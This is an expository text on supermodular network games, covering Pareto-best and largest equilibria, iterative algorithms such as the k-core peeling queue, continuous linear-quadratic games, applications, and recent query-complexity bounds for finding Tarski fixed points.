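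|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose new | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| All choose old | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 1, 2, 3 new; others old | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

No equilibrium is best for everyone. Player 3 can earn 6 only by choosing the new program along with all three neighbours, while player 4 can earn 6 only if player 3 chooses the old one. The third equilibrium has the highest total payoff because everyone uses the program they prefer and only the link between players 3 and 4 is mismatched.

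If all eight players preferred the new program, everyone choosing it would be the Pareto-best equilibrium, because each player would earn 2 from every neighbour, the most possible. But a player using the old program would still be worse off when a neighbour switched to the new one, so the condition in Theorem 7 would fail. The condition is therefore sufficient for a Pareto-best equilibrium but not necessary.

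*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) studies matching games with shared tastes and any number of options. Everyone choosing the most valuable option is always an equilibrium, and it maximises total payoff. The paper also bounds how bad the worst equilibrium can be. If there are two options, worth 1 and 2 per matching neighbour, a player in equilibrium earns at least the number of neighbours on the first option and at least twice the number on the second. A player who earns p therefore has at most p neighbours on the first option and p/2 on the second. So a player with d neighbours earns at least 2d/3, a third of the 2d they would earn if everyone chose the better option.

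Some networks reach this bound. Suppose six players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group. If two players in each group choose the worse option and one chooses the better, every player earns 2 from either option, so nobody gains by switching. If all six chose the better option, each would earn 6.

### Is the Pareto-best equilibrium also a Pareto-optimal outcome?

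A profile outside equilibrium can be better for everyone than the Pareto-best equilibrium, but not in adopt-or-not games like the eight-player one.

If spillovers are positive and each player earns a fixed amount from staying out, no set of adopters Pareto-dominates the largest equilibrium. Let S be the set of adopters in that equilibrium, and suppose a set T dominates it. Every player earns at least their staying-out payoff in S, since otherwise they would stay out. They therefore earn at least that much in T too. Every adopter in T is then willing to adopt, so no player's largest best response to T is below their action in T. By Tarski's formula, S is the largest profile with this property, so S contains T. Adopters in T earn at least as much in S, where at least as many others adopt. Players who stay out in T earn their fixed amount there and at least that much in S. Nobody is better off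 in T, which contradicts the assumption that T dominates S.

The proof also covers lotteries over profiles. If a lottery dominated S, each player who sometimes adopts would earn at least their staying-out payoff in some profile where they adopt. They would still earn at least that much if everyone who ever adopts in the lottery adopted together. The set of all these players is therefore contained in S. Every profile in the lottery is then contained in S too, so nobody earns more in the lottery than in S.

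A group of players cannot all gain by changing their actions together either. To gain, every member would have to adopt after the change, so no current adopter would leave. Everyone in the new set of adopters would be willing to adopt, so the new set could not extend beyond S. Langtry and colleagues prove that the largest equilibrium is the only coalition-proof equilibrium in their games with strictly positive spillovers, where the payoff from staying out can vary. Coalition-proof means roughly that no group can gain from a joint change that its members would then stick to. Players who can't agree on joint changes may still end up in another equilibrium.

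The proof of Pareto optimality fails if the payoff from staying out depends on what the other players do. In the earlier game, where two players can each pay 3 to produce something worth 2 to both, a player who stays out gets 2 if the other contributes and 0 otherwise. Neither contributes in the only equilibrium, although both would be better off if both did.

#### Total payoff

A Pareto-optimal outcome need not have the highest total payoff. In the eight-player game, the total payoff is 5 at the largest equilibrium and 6 if all eight players adopt. When all eight adopt, player 6 earns 1.5 instead of 0.5, player 7 earns 0.5 instead of 0, and player 8 earns −0.5 instead of 0. Adoption by all eight doesn't Pareto-dominate the equilibrium because player 8 is worse off.

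The gap exists because players ignore their neighbours' gains. When a player with m adopting neighbours adopts, their own payoff changes by m − 1.5 and each of those neighbours gains 1. The total payoff therefore changes by 2m − 1.5, which is positive even with one adopting neighbour, but a player adopts only if at least two neighbours do. If players could make payments, players 6 and 7 could compensate player 8 for adopting and still be better off.

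#### Continuous actions

When actions vary continuously, everyone can usually do better than the Pareto-best equilibrium. Take two linked players in the linear-quadratic game with a = 1 and φ = 1/4. Each player's best response is 1 plus a quarter of the other's hours, so in the only equilibrium both work 4/3 hours. Each then earns

4/3 − (4/3)²/2 + (1/4)·(4/3)² = 8/9, or about 0.89.

If both worked 2 hours, each would get a payoff of 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. This is not an equilibrium, because the best response to 2 hours is 1.5 hours, which gives a payoff of 1.125.

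At the equilibrium, a player's payoff is flat in their own hours, so working slightly more barely lowers it. But each extra hour raises the other player's payoff by φ times that player's hours, or 1/3, so both gain if both work slightly more. The general result for smooth payoffs uses the same reasoning, which requires that players be able to increase their actions. If hours were capped at 1.2, both players would work 1.2 hours in equilibrium, and no other feasible profile would be better for both.

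The stronger the complementarity, the larger the gap. The following table compares the equilibrium with the best profile in which both players work the same hours, with a = 1 and a cap of 10 hours:

| φ | Equilibrium hours | Payoff each | Best equal hours | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 10 | 10.00 |

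#### Coordination failure

The players in the linear-quadratic pair fall short of the best profile even though they are in the game's only equilibrium. Cooper and John use "coordination failure" for a different problem, in which players are stuck in one equilibrium although all of them prefer another. They developed the idea to explain how an economy can stay at a low level of activity because each firm or worker would do more if the others did, but none gains by doing more alone.

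Both problems can occur in one game. Suppose two traders search for each other, and a trader who makes effort x while the other makes effort x′ earns x·x′ − x³/3. This is a small version of a search model that Milgrom and Roberts analyse, with a particular cost of effort. The best response to x′ is √x′, so there are two equilibria. In one, both traders make an effort of 0 and earn 0. In the other, both make an effort of 1 and earn 2/3 each. If both made an effort of 2, each would earn 4/3.

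Traders stuck at 0 could solve their coordination failure by agreeing on an effort of 1, because neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. An agreement on 2 would not hold, since each would want to cut back to about 1.4. To reach 2, they would need a subsidy for effort or a way to enforce the agreement.

#### Continuous games without an efficiency gap

If payoffs have a kink, the largest equilibrium can give every player the highest payoff possible in any profile. Cooper and John discuss a model by John Bryant in which output per person equals the lowest effort anyone makes. Suppose each player's payoff is this output minus x²/2, where x is their own effort. Then every common effort from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, because a player who works more than the others adds nothing to output, and one who works less reduces output by more than they save in effort. Each player's payoff rises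 from 0 at the lowest equilibrium to 0.5 at the highest, and no profile gives anyone more.

The highest equilibrium is efficient because a player who cuts their effort alone reduces output as much as if everyone had cut theirs. That player therefore bears the same loss of output per person as in a joint cut. But in the linear-quadratic pair, part of the loss from one player's cut falls only on the other player.

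*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* applies a similar rule to organisations that collect data. Each pair exchanges equal amounts, up to the smaller of their two collections. The game is supermodular if one orders the profiles by how much data each organisation ends up with, rather than by how much it collects.

Suppose two organisations each value t units of data at 10t − t²/2 (up to t = 10, after which more data adds nothing), and each unit costs 4 to collect. Working alone, an organisation would collect 6 units and earn 18. With the exchange, any common amount from 3 to 4 units is an equilibrium. If both collect 3, each ends up with 6 units and earns 30. If both collect 4, each ends up with 8 and earns 32, which is the most they can both earn. The paper proves that the largest equilibrium is Pareto-optimal among all profiles for any number of organisations, even if their costs and benefits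 differ.

This result requires that every pair can exchange data. If organisations exchange data only with their neighbours on a network, the game may not be supermodular and may have no Pareto-best equilibrium. Suppose organisation 1 exchanges data with 2, and 2 also exchanges data with 3. If 3 collects more, 2 may need to collect less, and then has less to exchange with 1. Organisation 1 can therefore lose when 3 collects more, even though the two have no direct link.

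## How is the procedure run on a network, and how many steps does it take?

When a player on a network lowers their action, only their neighbours' best responses can change. A computer running top-down iteration can therefore keep a queue of the players who still need a check, instead of checking everyone again after each move.

### The queue

1. Set every player to their highest action and put all players in the queue.
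2. Take the player at the front of the queue and find their largest best response to their neighbours' current actions.
3. If it is lower than the player's current action, switch the player to it. Then put each of their neighbours at the back of the queue, except those who are already in it or already at their lowest action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

A player outside the queue is always playing their largest best response, because either no neighbour has moved since their last check, or they are already at their lowest action and have no reason to raise it when others lower theirs. So when the queue is empty, the players have reached an equilibrium.

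In the eight-player game, suppose the queue starts in the order 1 to 8. Players 1 to 7 each have at least two adopting neighbours when their turn comes, so they keep adopting. Player 8 has only one, so it stops adopting, which puts player 7 back in the queue. Player 7's only adopting neighbour is now player 6, so it stops too, and player 6 returns to the queue. Player 6 still has players 4 and 5, so it keeps adopting. The queue is empty after ten checks, and the remaining adopters are {1,2,3,4,5,6}.

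Two simpler versions need no queue. In the version Jackson and Zenou describe, all players move at once in each round. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (Ranzato, 2015) gives a round-robin version, the Robinson–Topkis algorithm, in which players update in turn until a full pass changes nothing. In the eight-player game, each version takes three rounds of eight checks, or 24 in total. If the round-robin starts with player 8 and works backwards, players 8 and 7 both leave in the first pass, so 16 checks are enough.

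### Counting the work

With two actions, each player changes at most once, because players who leave never come back. When a player leaves, only their neighbours can be added to the queue. Each link has two ends, so a network with n players and L links needs at most n + 2L checks. The eight-player network has nine links, so it needs at most 8 + 18 = 26 checks.

The queue saves more checks on long, thin networks. Suppose 100 players stand in a line and each needs two adopting neighbours. The two players at the ends leave first, then the next two, until the line is empty. If everyone moves at once in each round, this takes 50 rounds of 100 checks, or 5,000 checks. The queue needs at most 100 + 198 = 298.

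A player with 1,000 neighbours may return to the queue many times, and counting all 1,000 at every check is slow. It is faster to store each player's number of adopting neighbours and subtract 1 whenever a neighbour stops adopting. Each link then causes at most two subtractions in the whole run, so the running time is proportional to the number of players plus the number of links. A network of a million players with ten neighbours each needs at most ten million subtractions, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

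If each player has N ordered actions, a player can move down at most N − 1 times, so the bound on checks becomes n + 2L(N − 1). For the eight-player network with three levels, the bound is 8 + 36 = 44. Each check also takes longer because the computer must compare more actions, and this becomes a serious problem if a player has too many actions to list.

### Ties

As before, an indifferent player must take the higher action, because otherwise the run can end below the largest equilibrium. Rounding errors can break ties the wrong way. Suppose a player adopts only if all ten of their neighbours do, and a program checks this by adding 0.1 for each neighbour who adopts and requiring a total of at least 1. In standard floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so the program wrongly removes the player from the adopters even when all ten neighbours adopt. Counting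 neighbours in whole numbers avoids this.

### Why the order of moves does not matter

The earlier proof that top-down iteration never passes below an equilibrium also applies when players update one at a time, in any order. As long as everyone who wants to move eventually gets a turn, the players end at the largest equilibrium.

The players can therefore run the procedure themselves. Each needs to know only their own payoffs and their neighbours' current actions, and nobody has to time the moves or see the whole network. Old information does no harm if it is eventually updated. Since actions only fall, a player with old information overestimates the neighbours' actions, and so moves down too little at first but never too far. Players cannot tell from their own neighbourhood whether the run has finished. In the eight-player game, for instance, player 1 doesn't see players 7 and 8 leave.

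Neary proves a similar result for any starting profile when players have two actions and no ties. If players may only move down, they reach the same profile whatever order they move in, after at most n changes. This profile may not be an equilibrium, because some players may want to move up. If players may then only move up, they reach an equilibrium after at most 2n changes in total. The two colleagues who start at (1,0) would alternate forever if they moved simultaneously, but with this procedure they end at (0,0). If they make the upward moves first, they end at (1,1).

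### The k-core

When every player needs at least k adopting neighbours, the algorithm repeatedly deletes players with fewer than k remaining neighbours. The remaining players form the k-core, the largest set of players who each have at least k neighbours inside the set. By Tarski's formula, these players are the adopters in the largest equilibrium.

In the eight-player network, the 1-core contains everyone, the 2-core is {1,2,3,4,5,6}, and the 3-core is empty. Langtry and colleagues trace the k-core to Seidman (1983). They credit Gagnon and Goyal's *Networks, Markets, and Inequality* (2017) with introducing it into economics and proving that it gives the largest equilibrium. In Gagnon and Goyal's model, people choose whether to take part in their social network and whether to take part in a market, and the core of the network determines what each person chooses. Gagnon and Goyal aim to explain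 why markets strengthen social ties in some places and weaken them in others.

A player's peeling value is the highest k for which the player belongs to the k-core. In an adopt-or-not game with a common threshold, it determines whether the player adopts in the largest equilibrium. A player with many neighbours can still have a low peeling value. For example, a player with 1,000 neighbours who have no other links has a peeling value of 1, and so never adopts if adopting requires two neighbours to adopt.

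A single sequence of runs can find every player's peeling value. The 2-core lies inside the 1-core, the 3-core inside the 2-core, and so on, so each run can start where the last one stopped, and each player still leaves only once.

#### Unequal thresholds

The queue works just as well when players have different thresholds, because each can compare the number of adopting neighbours with their own threshold. Langtry and colleagues show that the result is still a core, but of a network with different link weights. For players with positive thresholds, they divide the weight of each link by the player's threshold, so that everyone needs a total weight of 1. This lets them use the same tools for games that depend on the number of adopting neighbours and games that depend on the share.

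The same procedure finds the smallest equilibrium when the roles of the two actions are exchanged. A player with d neighbours who adopts when at least k of them do is willing to stay out when at least d − k of them stay out. The largest set of players who can stay out together is again a core, and everyone outside it adopts in the smallest equilibrium. This set matters most when some players adopt whatever the others do, since they may lead others to adopt.

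#### When payoffs or links change

A small change can have no effect or a large one. In an example by Langtry and colleagues, weakening one link from 2 to 1 leaves the largest equilibrium unchanged, but weakening it further to 0.98 makes three players stop adopting. With only two actions, any player who responds switches completely, so the effect doesn't fade as it spreads.

After a change that makes adopting less attractive, the computer can start from the old largest equilibrium instead of from the top, because the new largest equilibrium is at or below the old one. Only the directly affected players need to be in the queue at the start.

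This shortcut fails when adopting becomes more attractive. Suppose only players 1 to 6 of the eight have adopted, and player 8's cost falls to 0.9, so that player 8 needs only one adopting neighbour. Everyone adopting is now the largest equilibrium. But best responses from the old equilibrium change nothing, because player 7 won't adopt until player 8 does, and player 8 won't adopt until player 7 does. Running the procedure from the top, with everyone adopting, finds the new equilibrium.

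### Finding the other equilibria

The two runs quickly find the largest and smallest equilibria, but they don't find those in between. Leung (2020), in *Equilibrium computation in discrete network games*, notes that finding every equilibrium generally requires an exhaustive search. His method shrinks the search by using players with a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. These players' actions are known in advance, so they divide the network into pieces that one can search separately.

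For example, suppose adopting becomes so costly for player 4 in the eight-player game that this player never adopts. Player 8 never adopts either. The other six players form two groups, {1,2,3} and {5,6,7}, with no links between them. Each group has 2³ = 8 profiles, so there are 16 to check instead of 256. Combining any equilibrium of one group with any equilibrium of the other gives an equilibrium of the whole game.

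Leung proves that if players influence one another weakly enough, the number of payoff calculations typically grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of players. The power rises with the strength of influence. In his simulations, when influence was too strong for the theorem to apply, the running time could grow exponentially.

### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, top-down iteration may approach the largest equilibrium without ever reaching it, so one needs a rule for stopping. Running the procedure from both ends provides one. Take the linear-quadratic pair with a = 1, φ = 1/4 and a cap of 4 hours, where each player's best response is 1 plus a quarter of the other's hours:

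| Round | Hours from above | Hours from below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1.3125 | 0.0625 |

Every equilibrium lies between the two runs, so after three rounds we know the answer to within 0.0625 hours. Both runs approach 4/3 hours. The gap between them shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round, and falls below a thousandth of an hour after six.

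It is less safe to run the procedure only from above and stop when the hours barely change. With φ = 0.99 and a high enough cap, the equilibrium is 100 hours each, and each round removes only 1% of the remaining distance. When the hours change by 0.01 per round, they are still about 1 hour above the equilibrium.

The gap may also never close. In the earlier search game with best response √x′, a run from above approaches an effort of 1, while a run from below stays at 0, because both efforts are equilibria. So a gap that remains after many rounds can mean either slow convergence or several equilibria.

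#### How fast the gap closes on a larger network

On a larger network, the speed depends on φ and on the network's largest eigenvalue, λ. In a connected network, each player can be given a positive weight so that the neighbours' weights add up to λ times the player's own. If the gaps between the two runs are proportional to these weights, each round multiplies them by φλ, or by less if the cap is binding. Any other gaps are smaller than some multiple of the weights, so they also shrink to zero if φλ is below 1.

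If everyone has d neighbours, λ equals d. For the eight-player network, λ is about 2.49, which lies between the average number of neighbours, 2.25, and the highest, 3. The runs therefore converge without a cap if φ is below about 0.40. Making the gap a thousand times smaller takes about 15 rounds with φ = 0.25 and about 1,900 with φ = 0.4, which is just below the limit.

The same condition determines whether the game has an equilibrium without a cap. Bramoullé and Kranton report that an equilibrium exists if φλ is below 1, and that above 1 the players' responses to one another grow without limit. If no player is at the cap, one can also skip the iteration and solve the best-response equations, one for each player.

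#### Hours and network position

When φλ is below 1 and no cap binds, a player's equilibrium hours are

a × (1 + φ·w₁ + φ²·w₂ + φ³·w₃ + …),

where w_k is the number of walks of k links that start at the player. A walk may pass through the same player more than once. The sum in brackets is a version of Katz–Bonacich centrality, a measure of how well connected a player is that gives less weight to longer walks. Bramoullé and Kranton credit the link between this measure and equilibrium to Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006).

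Bottom-up iteration adds the terms of this sum one at a time. In the linear-quadratic pair, exactly one walk of each length starts from each player, so the hours are 1, then 1 + 1/4, then 1 + 1/4 + 1/16, as in the table.

Here are the hours on the eight-player network with a = 1, φ = 0.25 and no binding cap, next to the peeling values:

| Player | Neighbours | Peeling value | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
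| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.93 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.53 |

Players 1, 5 and 7 each have two neighbours, but player 5 works the most of the three because its neighbours, 4 and 6, are both well connected. In the adopt-or-not game most of these differences disappear, since players 1 to 6 all adopt and players 7 and 8 don't.

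#### One equilibrium with a cap

With a cap, the linear-quadratic game always has an equilibrium, even when φλ is above 1. *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities* (Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan, 2014) studies when there is only one, and its working-paper version proves that the equilibrium is always unique when best responses are linear up to the cap.

A short argument shows why, provided that a is positive. Suppose the largest equilibrium y differs from the smallest equilibrium z. Choose the player i for whom the ratio y_i/z_i is highest, and let t be that ratio, so t is above 1. Player i works less in z than in y and so is below the cap in z, which means z_i = a + φ·(the neighbours' hours in z). No neighbour works more than t times as many hours in y as in z. Therefore

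y_i ≤ a + φt·(the neighbours' hours in z) < t·(a + φ·(the neighbours' hours in z)) = t·z_i.

But t·z_i equals y_i, so y_i would have to be less than itself. The two equilibria must be the same.

The strict inequality requires a to be positive. If a = 0, φ = 2 and the cap is 4, a pair of players has equilibria at 0 and 4 hours each. If a = 1, the run from below goes 0, 1, 3, 4, and the run from above stays at 4.

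Belhaj and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to concave best responses, which rise by less and less as the neighbours do more, and to some that are not concave. For concave best responses, the argument above still works if players choose positive effort even when their neighbours choose zero. Otherwise there can be several equilibria. In the earlier search game, the best response √x′ is concave, but efforts of 0 and 1 are both equilibria. In an adopt-or-not game, the best response jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it is not concave, and there can be several equilibria.

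A cap also changes how shocks spread. Suppose the cap is 2 hours on the eight-player network, again with a = 1 and φ = 0.25. Players 1 to 6 then all work 2 hours, although their centralities differ. If player 8's direct return to effort rises slightly, players 7 and 8 work more, but player 6 is already at the cap and can't, so the increase spreads no further. Without a binding cap, everyone would work more.

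Centrality still helps to find the hours of the players below the cap. Once we know which players are at the cap, their fixed hours add to the other players' direct returns. *A note on Network Games with strategic complements and the Katz-Bonacich centrality* (Passacantando and Raciti, 2021) derives a formula that connects the capped equilibrium to centrality, and proves that no player works more in equilibrium than in the socially optimal profile.

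### Uses

Economists and engineers have used the procedure in games with as few as two players and in games with thousands of decisions. Jackson and Zenou say that Calvó-Armengol and Jackson used it to calculate the largest equilibrium in a labour-market model, where people gain more from investing in skills if their contacts can tell them about jobs.

*Adaptive Modulation in Network-coded Two-way Relay Channel* (Ding, Sadeghi and Kennedy, 2016) studies two wireless users who exchange messages through a relay. Each chooses how many bits to send per symbol, with 0 meaning no transmission. One part of user i's cost is (a_j + 1)/(a_i + 1), where a_i is the number of bits user i sends and a_j is the number the other user sends. If the other user sends 1 bit, moving from 0 bits to 1 lowers this part from 2 to 1. If the other user sends 3 bits, the same move lowers it from 4 to 2. A user therefore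 gains more from sending more bits when the other user also sends more, and the game is supermodular.

The two users can find the largest and smallest equilibria while transmitting, by updating their choices in response to each other. The smallest is Pareto-best here, because each user does worse when the other sends more. In simulations, the users had similar error rates at both equilibria to those under the usual method, in which each user ignores the other's choice, but they made significantly better use of the channel.

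In *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games*, Graham and Pelican (2023) use bottom-up iteration to estimate payoffs from observed choices. In their model, a player adopts if the benefits, including those from friends' adoption, exceed a random personal distaste. They assume that players end up at the smallest equilibrium, so to estimate the payoffs they need the probability that this equilibrium is the observed set of adopters. In a large game, this probability is hard to estimate by drawing everyone's distaste at random and counting how often the observed set appears, because it almost never would.

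They instead draw one distaste at a time, restricting each draw to guarantee the observed outcome, and then correct for the restriction. For each observed adopter, they find the highest distaste at which that player would still adopt. To do this, they suppose the player stays out and any adopters whose distastes haven't been drawn yet are certain to adopt, and then run bottom-up iteration to see which friends adopt. The player's distaste must be low enough to make adopting worthwhile with only those friends. For example, if two friends both go to a concert and one would go only if the other does, the other must be willing to go alone. Otherwise both would stay home in the smallest equilibrium.

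Graham and Pelican tested the method on simulated games in which the true strength of friends' influence was 0.20. When they estimated it from a single network of 500 players, with 100 draws per calculation, the average estimate was 0.197. But the 95% confidence intervals understated the uncertainty. They contained the true value only 87% of the time, compared with 94% when the data came from 100 separate games of 20 players.

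Graham and Pelican also applied it to Nyakatoke, a village in Tanzania, using data on which households could rely on each other for help. Each of 116 households decides whether to form a link to each of the other 115, which makes 13,340 yes-or-no decisions. The payoffs have 243 parameters. A link is worth more if a third household has links to both sides and can act as a referee. In this model, the value of one link doesn't depend on the household's own other links, so a computer can treat each decision as a separate player with two actions. Bottom-up iteration then needs at most 13,340 changes, although the game has 2¹³³⁴⁰ profiles. The estimates hardly changed whether they used 1, 10 or 100 draws, but the statistical properties of estimates from a single network of this kind are still unknown.

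The results also depend on the assumption that people play the smallest equilibrium. Graham and Pelican consider this assumption most natural when people start without the action and must opt in, as with a new technology. They suggest using the largest equilibrium when people start with the action and must opt out, which only requires starting the iteration with everyone taking the action.

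## How hard is the search when each player has very many actions?

Top-down iteration may have to step through every level of every player's action. This is quick if there are few enough actions to list, but a computer can also work with action sets that are too large to list. For example, a price that can be written in 64 bits has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible levels.

Suppose two shops set such prices, and each wants to charge one unit less than the other, or 0 if the other charges 0. A shop loses the square of the distance between its price and this target. The game is supermodular because the target never falls when the other shop raises its price. In the only equilibrium, both charge 0. Top-down iteration lowers both prices by one unit per round, so a computer that completes a billion rounds a second would need about 585 years to reach it.

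Yet the payoff rule fits on one line, and a profile of two prices has only 128 binary digits. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (Dang, Qi and Ye, 2020) therefore measures a method's running time against the number of digits in a profile, not the number of profiles. By this standard, top-down iteration is exponentially slow, because adding one binary digit to each price can double the number of rounds.

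### Queries and fixed points

Let k be the number of coordinates in a profile, which is the number of players if each action is a single number. Let n now be the number of levels of each coordinate. In each query, we choose a profile x and compute B(x), everyone's largest best responses to x. A profile with B(x) = x is an equilibrium, so the task is to find such a fixed point with few queries. We know in advance only that B is monotone, meaning that if x ≤ y, then B(x) ≤ B(y).

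Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) prove in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* that finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially the same problem as finding a fixed point of a monotone map on a grid. One direction is immediate because B is such a map. For the other, they turn any monotone map f into a game in which player 1 chooses a grid point x and player 2 chooses a grid point y. Player 1 loses the squared distance between x and y, and player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x). Player 1 therefore copies y and player 2 chooses f(x), so in equilibrium x = y = f(x). The game is supermodular because f is monotone.

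### The largest equilibrium

Finding the largest equilibrium can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. It is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Etessami and colleagues connect the two problems with a one-dimensional map. They work with the smallest fixed point, and the version below mirrors their argument for the largest.

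A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ assignments of true and false. We number these from 1 to 2ᵐ and add an extra level 0. Let f(0) = 0, and for x ≥ 1 let f(x) = x if assignment x makes the formula true and f(x) = x − 1 if it does not. This map is monotone because f(x) is always x or x − 1, and it is quick to compute because we only have to evaluate the formula at assignment x. Its fixed points are 0 and the assignments that make the formula true.

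For the formula "p or q, and not p", the map is:

| Level | p | q | Formula | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | true | true | false | 3 |
| 3 | true | false | false | 2 |
| 2 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 1 | false | false | false | 0 |
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Top-down iteration goes from 4 to 3 to 2 and stops. In general, the largest fixed point is above 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method for finding the largest fixed point would solve satisfiability. Since f can be turned into a game as above, finding the largest equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players whose actions are single numbers.

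A method that can query f but not see its formula must try every level in the worst case, because any level it skips might be a fixed point. With k coordinates, it needs on the order of k·n queries in the worst case. Top-down iteration needs no more than that, so no other query-only method can have a much better worst case.

### Any equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is much easier if any one will do. In one dimension, binary search queries the middle level m. If f(m) = m, the search is over. If f(m) is below m, f maps the levels from the lowest up to f(m) into themselves, so by Tarski's theorem one of them is a fixed point. If f(m) is above m, there is a fixed point at or above f(m). Each query removes about half of the remaining levels, so about log₂ n queries are enough. If the level is a 64-bit number, that is about 64 queries.

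The result may be a poor equilibrium. Suppose two players choose levels from 0 to 8 and have the same best responses:

| Other player's level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

There are two equilibria, one with both players at 1 and one with both at 7. Binary search for a common level starts at 4, where the best response is 3, so it continues with levels 0 to 3. It then tries 2 and 1, and stops at 1. If spillovers are positive, both players like the equilibrium at 7 at least as much, but the search discarded the upper levels once the best response at 4 showed that the lower ones contained an equilibrium. Top-down iteration starts at 8, moves to 7 and stops.

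With two coordinates, one binary search runs inside another:

1. Fix the second coordinate at its middle level m.
2. Use binary search to find a level x for which the first coordinate of f(x, m) is x.
3. Look at the second coordinate of f(x, m). If it equals m, then (x, m) is a fixed point. If it is above m, there is a fixed point at or above (x, m), and if it is below m, there is one at or below (x, m).
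4. Repeat with the remaining half of the second coordinate's levels.

For two coordinates, the search takes about log n rounds of log n queries each, or 64² = 4,096 queries for two 64-bit numbers. Dang and colleagues extend the method to k coordinates, which takes on the order of (log n)ᵏ queries, or about 10¹⁸ for ten 64-bit numbers.

When two players each choose a single number, the inner search is unnecessary because a player's best response does not depend on their own action. One query finds player 1's best response to m, and another finds player 2's best response to that. For the two shops, the search takes about 128 queries instead of 585 years of iteration. Their game has only one equilibrium, so the search finds the largest.

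On a network, the same shortcut works for any group of players who have no links to one another. Once everyone else's actions are fixed, one query gives the group's best responses, so only the players outside the group count as coordinates. In the eight-player network, players 2, 5 and 8 form such a group, which leaves five coordinates. If all the other players are linked only to one central player, one coordinate is left, however many players there are.

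### How many queries are necessary?

Etessami and colleagues proved that two coordinates require on the order of (log n)² queries, even for randomized methods. They conjectured that a small number k of coordinates would require (log n)ᵏ, but Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani then solved the three-coordinate problem in (log n)² queries. Their method still runs one search inside another, but the inner search looks for a profile where f lowers no coordinate, or one where f raises no coordinate, instead of an exact fixed point. Either kind of profile is enough to halve the range of the outer search. With one of the three coordinates fixed, the inner search takes about log n queries.

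Haslebacher and Lill (2025), in *A Levelset Algorithm for 3D-Tarski*, give a simpler method with the same bound. They search among profiles whose coordinates have the same sum. No two of these profiles are comparable, but the join or meet of two or three of them can be the kind of profile the outer search needs.

*The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, March 2026) showed that (log n)² queries are also enough for four coordinates. In October, *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave a method for any number of coordinates k that needs on the order of 5ᵏ·(log n)^⌈log k⌉ queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The method reduces a problem with k coordinates to a series of problems with fewer than half as many coordinates, so doubling k raises the exponent of log n by only about one.

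The table compares the power of log n in these bounds, using the slightly sharper exponent that the October paper also proves:

| Coordinates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested binary search | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Best method in 2022 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Best method in March 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Best method in October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
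| Proven minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The October paper also proves that the exponent must grow in proportion to log k, even if the method uses randomness and there is only one fixed point. Liu and Wang (2026) independently proved in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* that no fixed power of log n is enough for every k, at least for methods without randomness.

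Liu and Wang start with the problem of finding a hidden number between 1 and M, which takes about log M comparisons. They then hide the result of each comparison at the fixed point of a separate, smaller problem. Each comparison now requires a complete search, so the total work is the number of comparisons times the work of each search. They combine these problems into one monotone map with 4d + 1 coordinates, where d is the number of coordinates in each smaller problem. Roughly quadrupling the number of coordinates therefore adds a factor of log n to the minimum work.

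More compact constructions followed within weeks. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that (log n)³ is the right order for eight to ten coordinates, even for quantum computers. The construction in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) only has to triple the number of coordinates to gain each extra factor of log n. Its bound applies to methods without randomness and gives the last row of the table. The smallest case that remains open is five coordinates, where the exponent could be 2 or 3.

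### From queries to running time

A query count leaves out the computation between queries, which can be very large. Etessami and colleagues note that the March 2026 method may have to track an exponential amount of information to choose its next query, and the October method builds on the same framework. Haslebacher and Lill's method for three coordinates is fast in both respects, because its other computations also take on the order of (log n)² steps.

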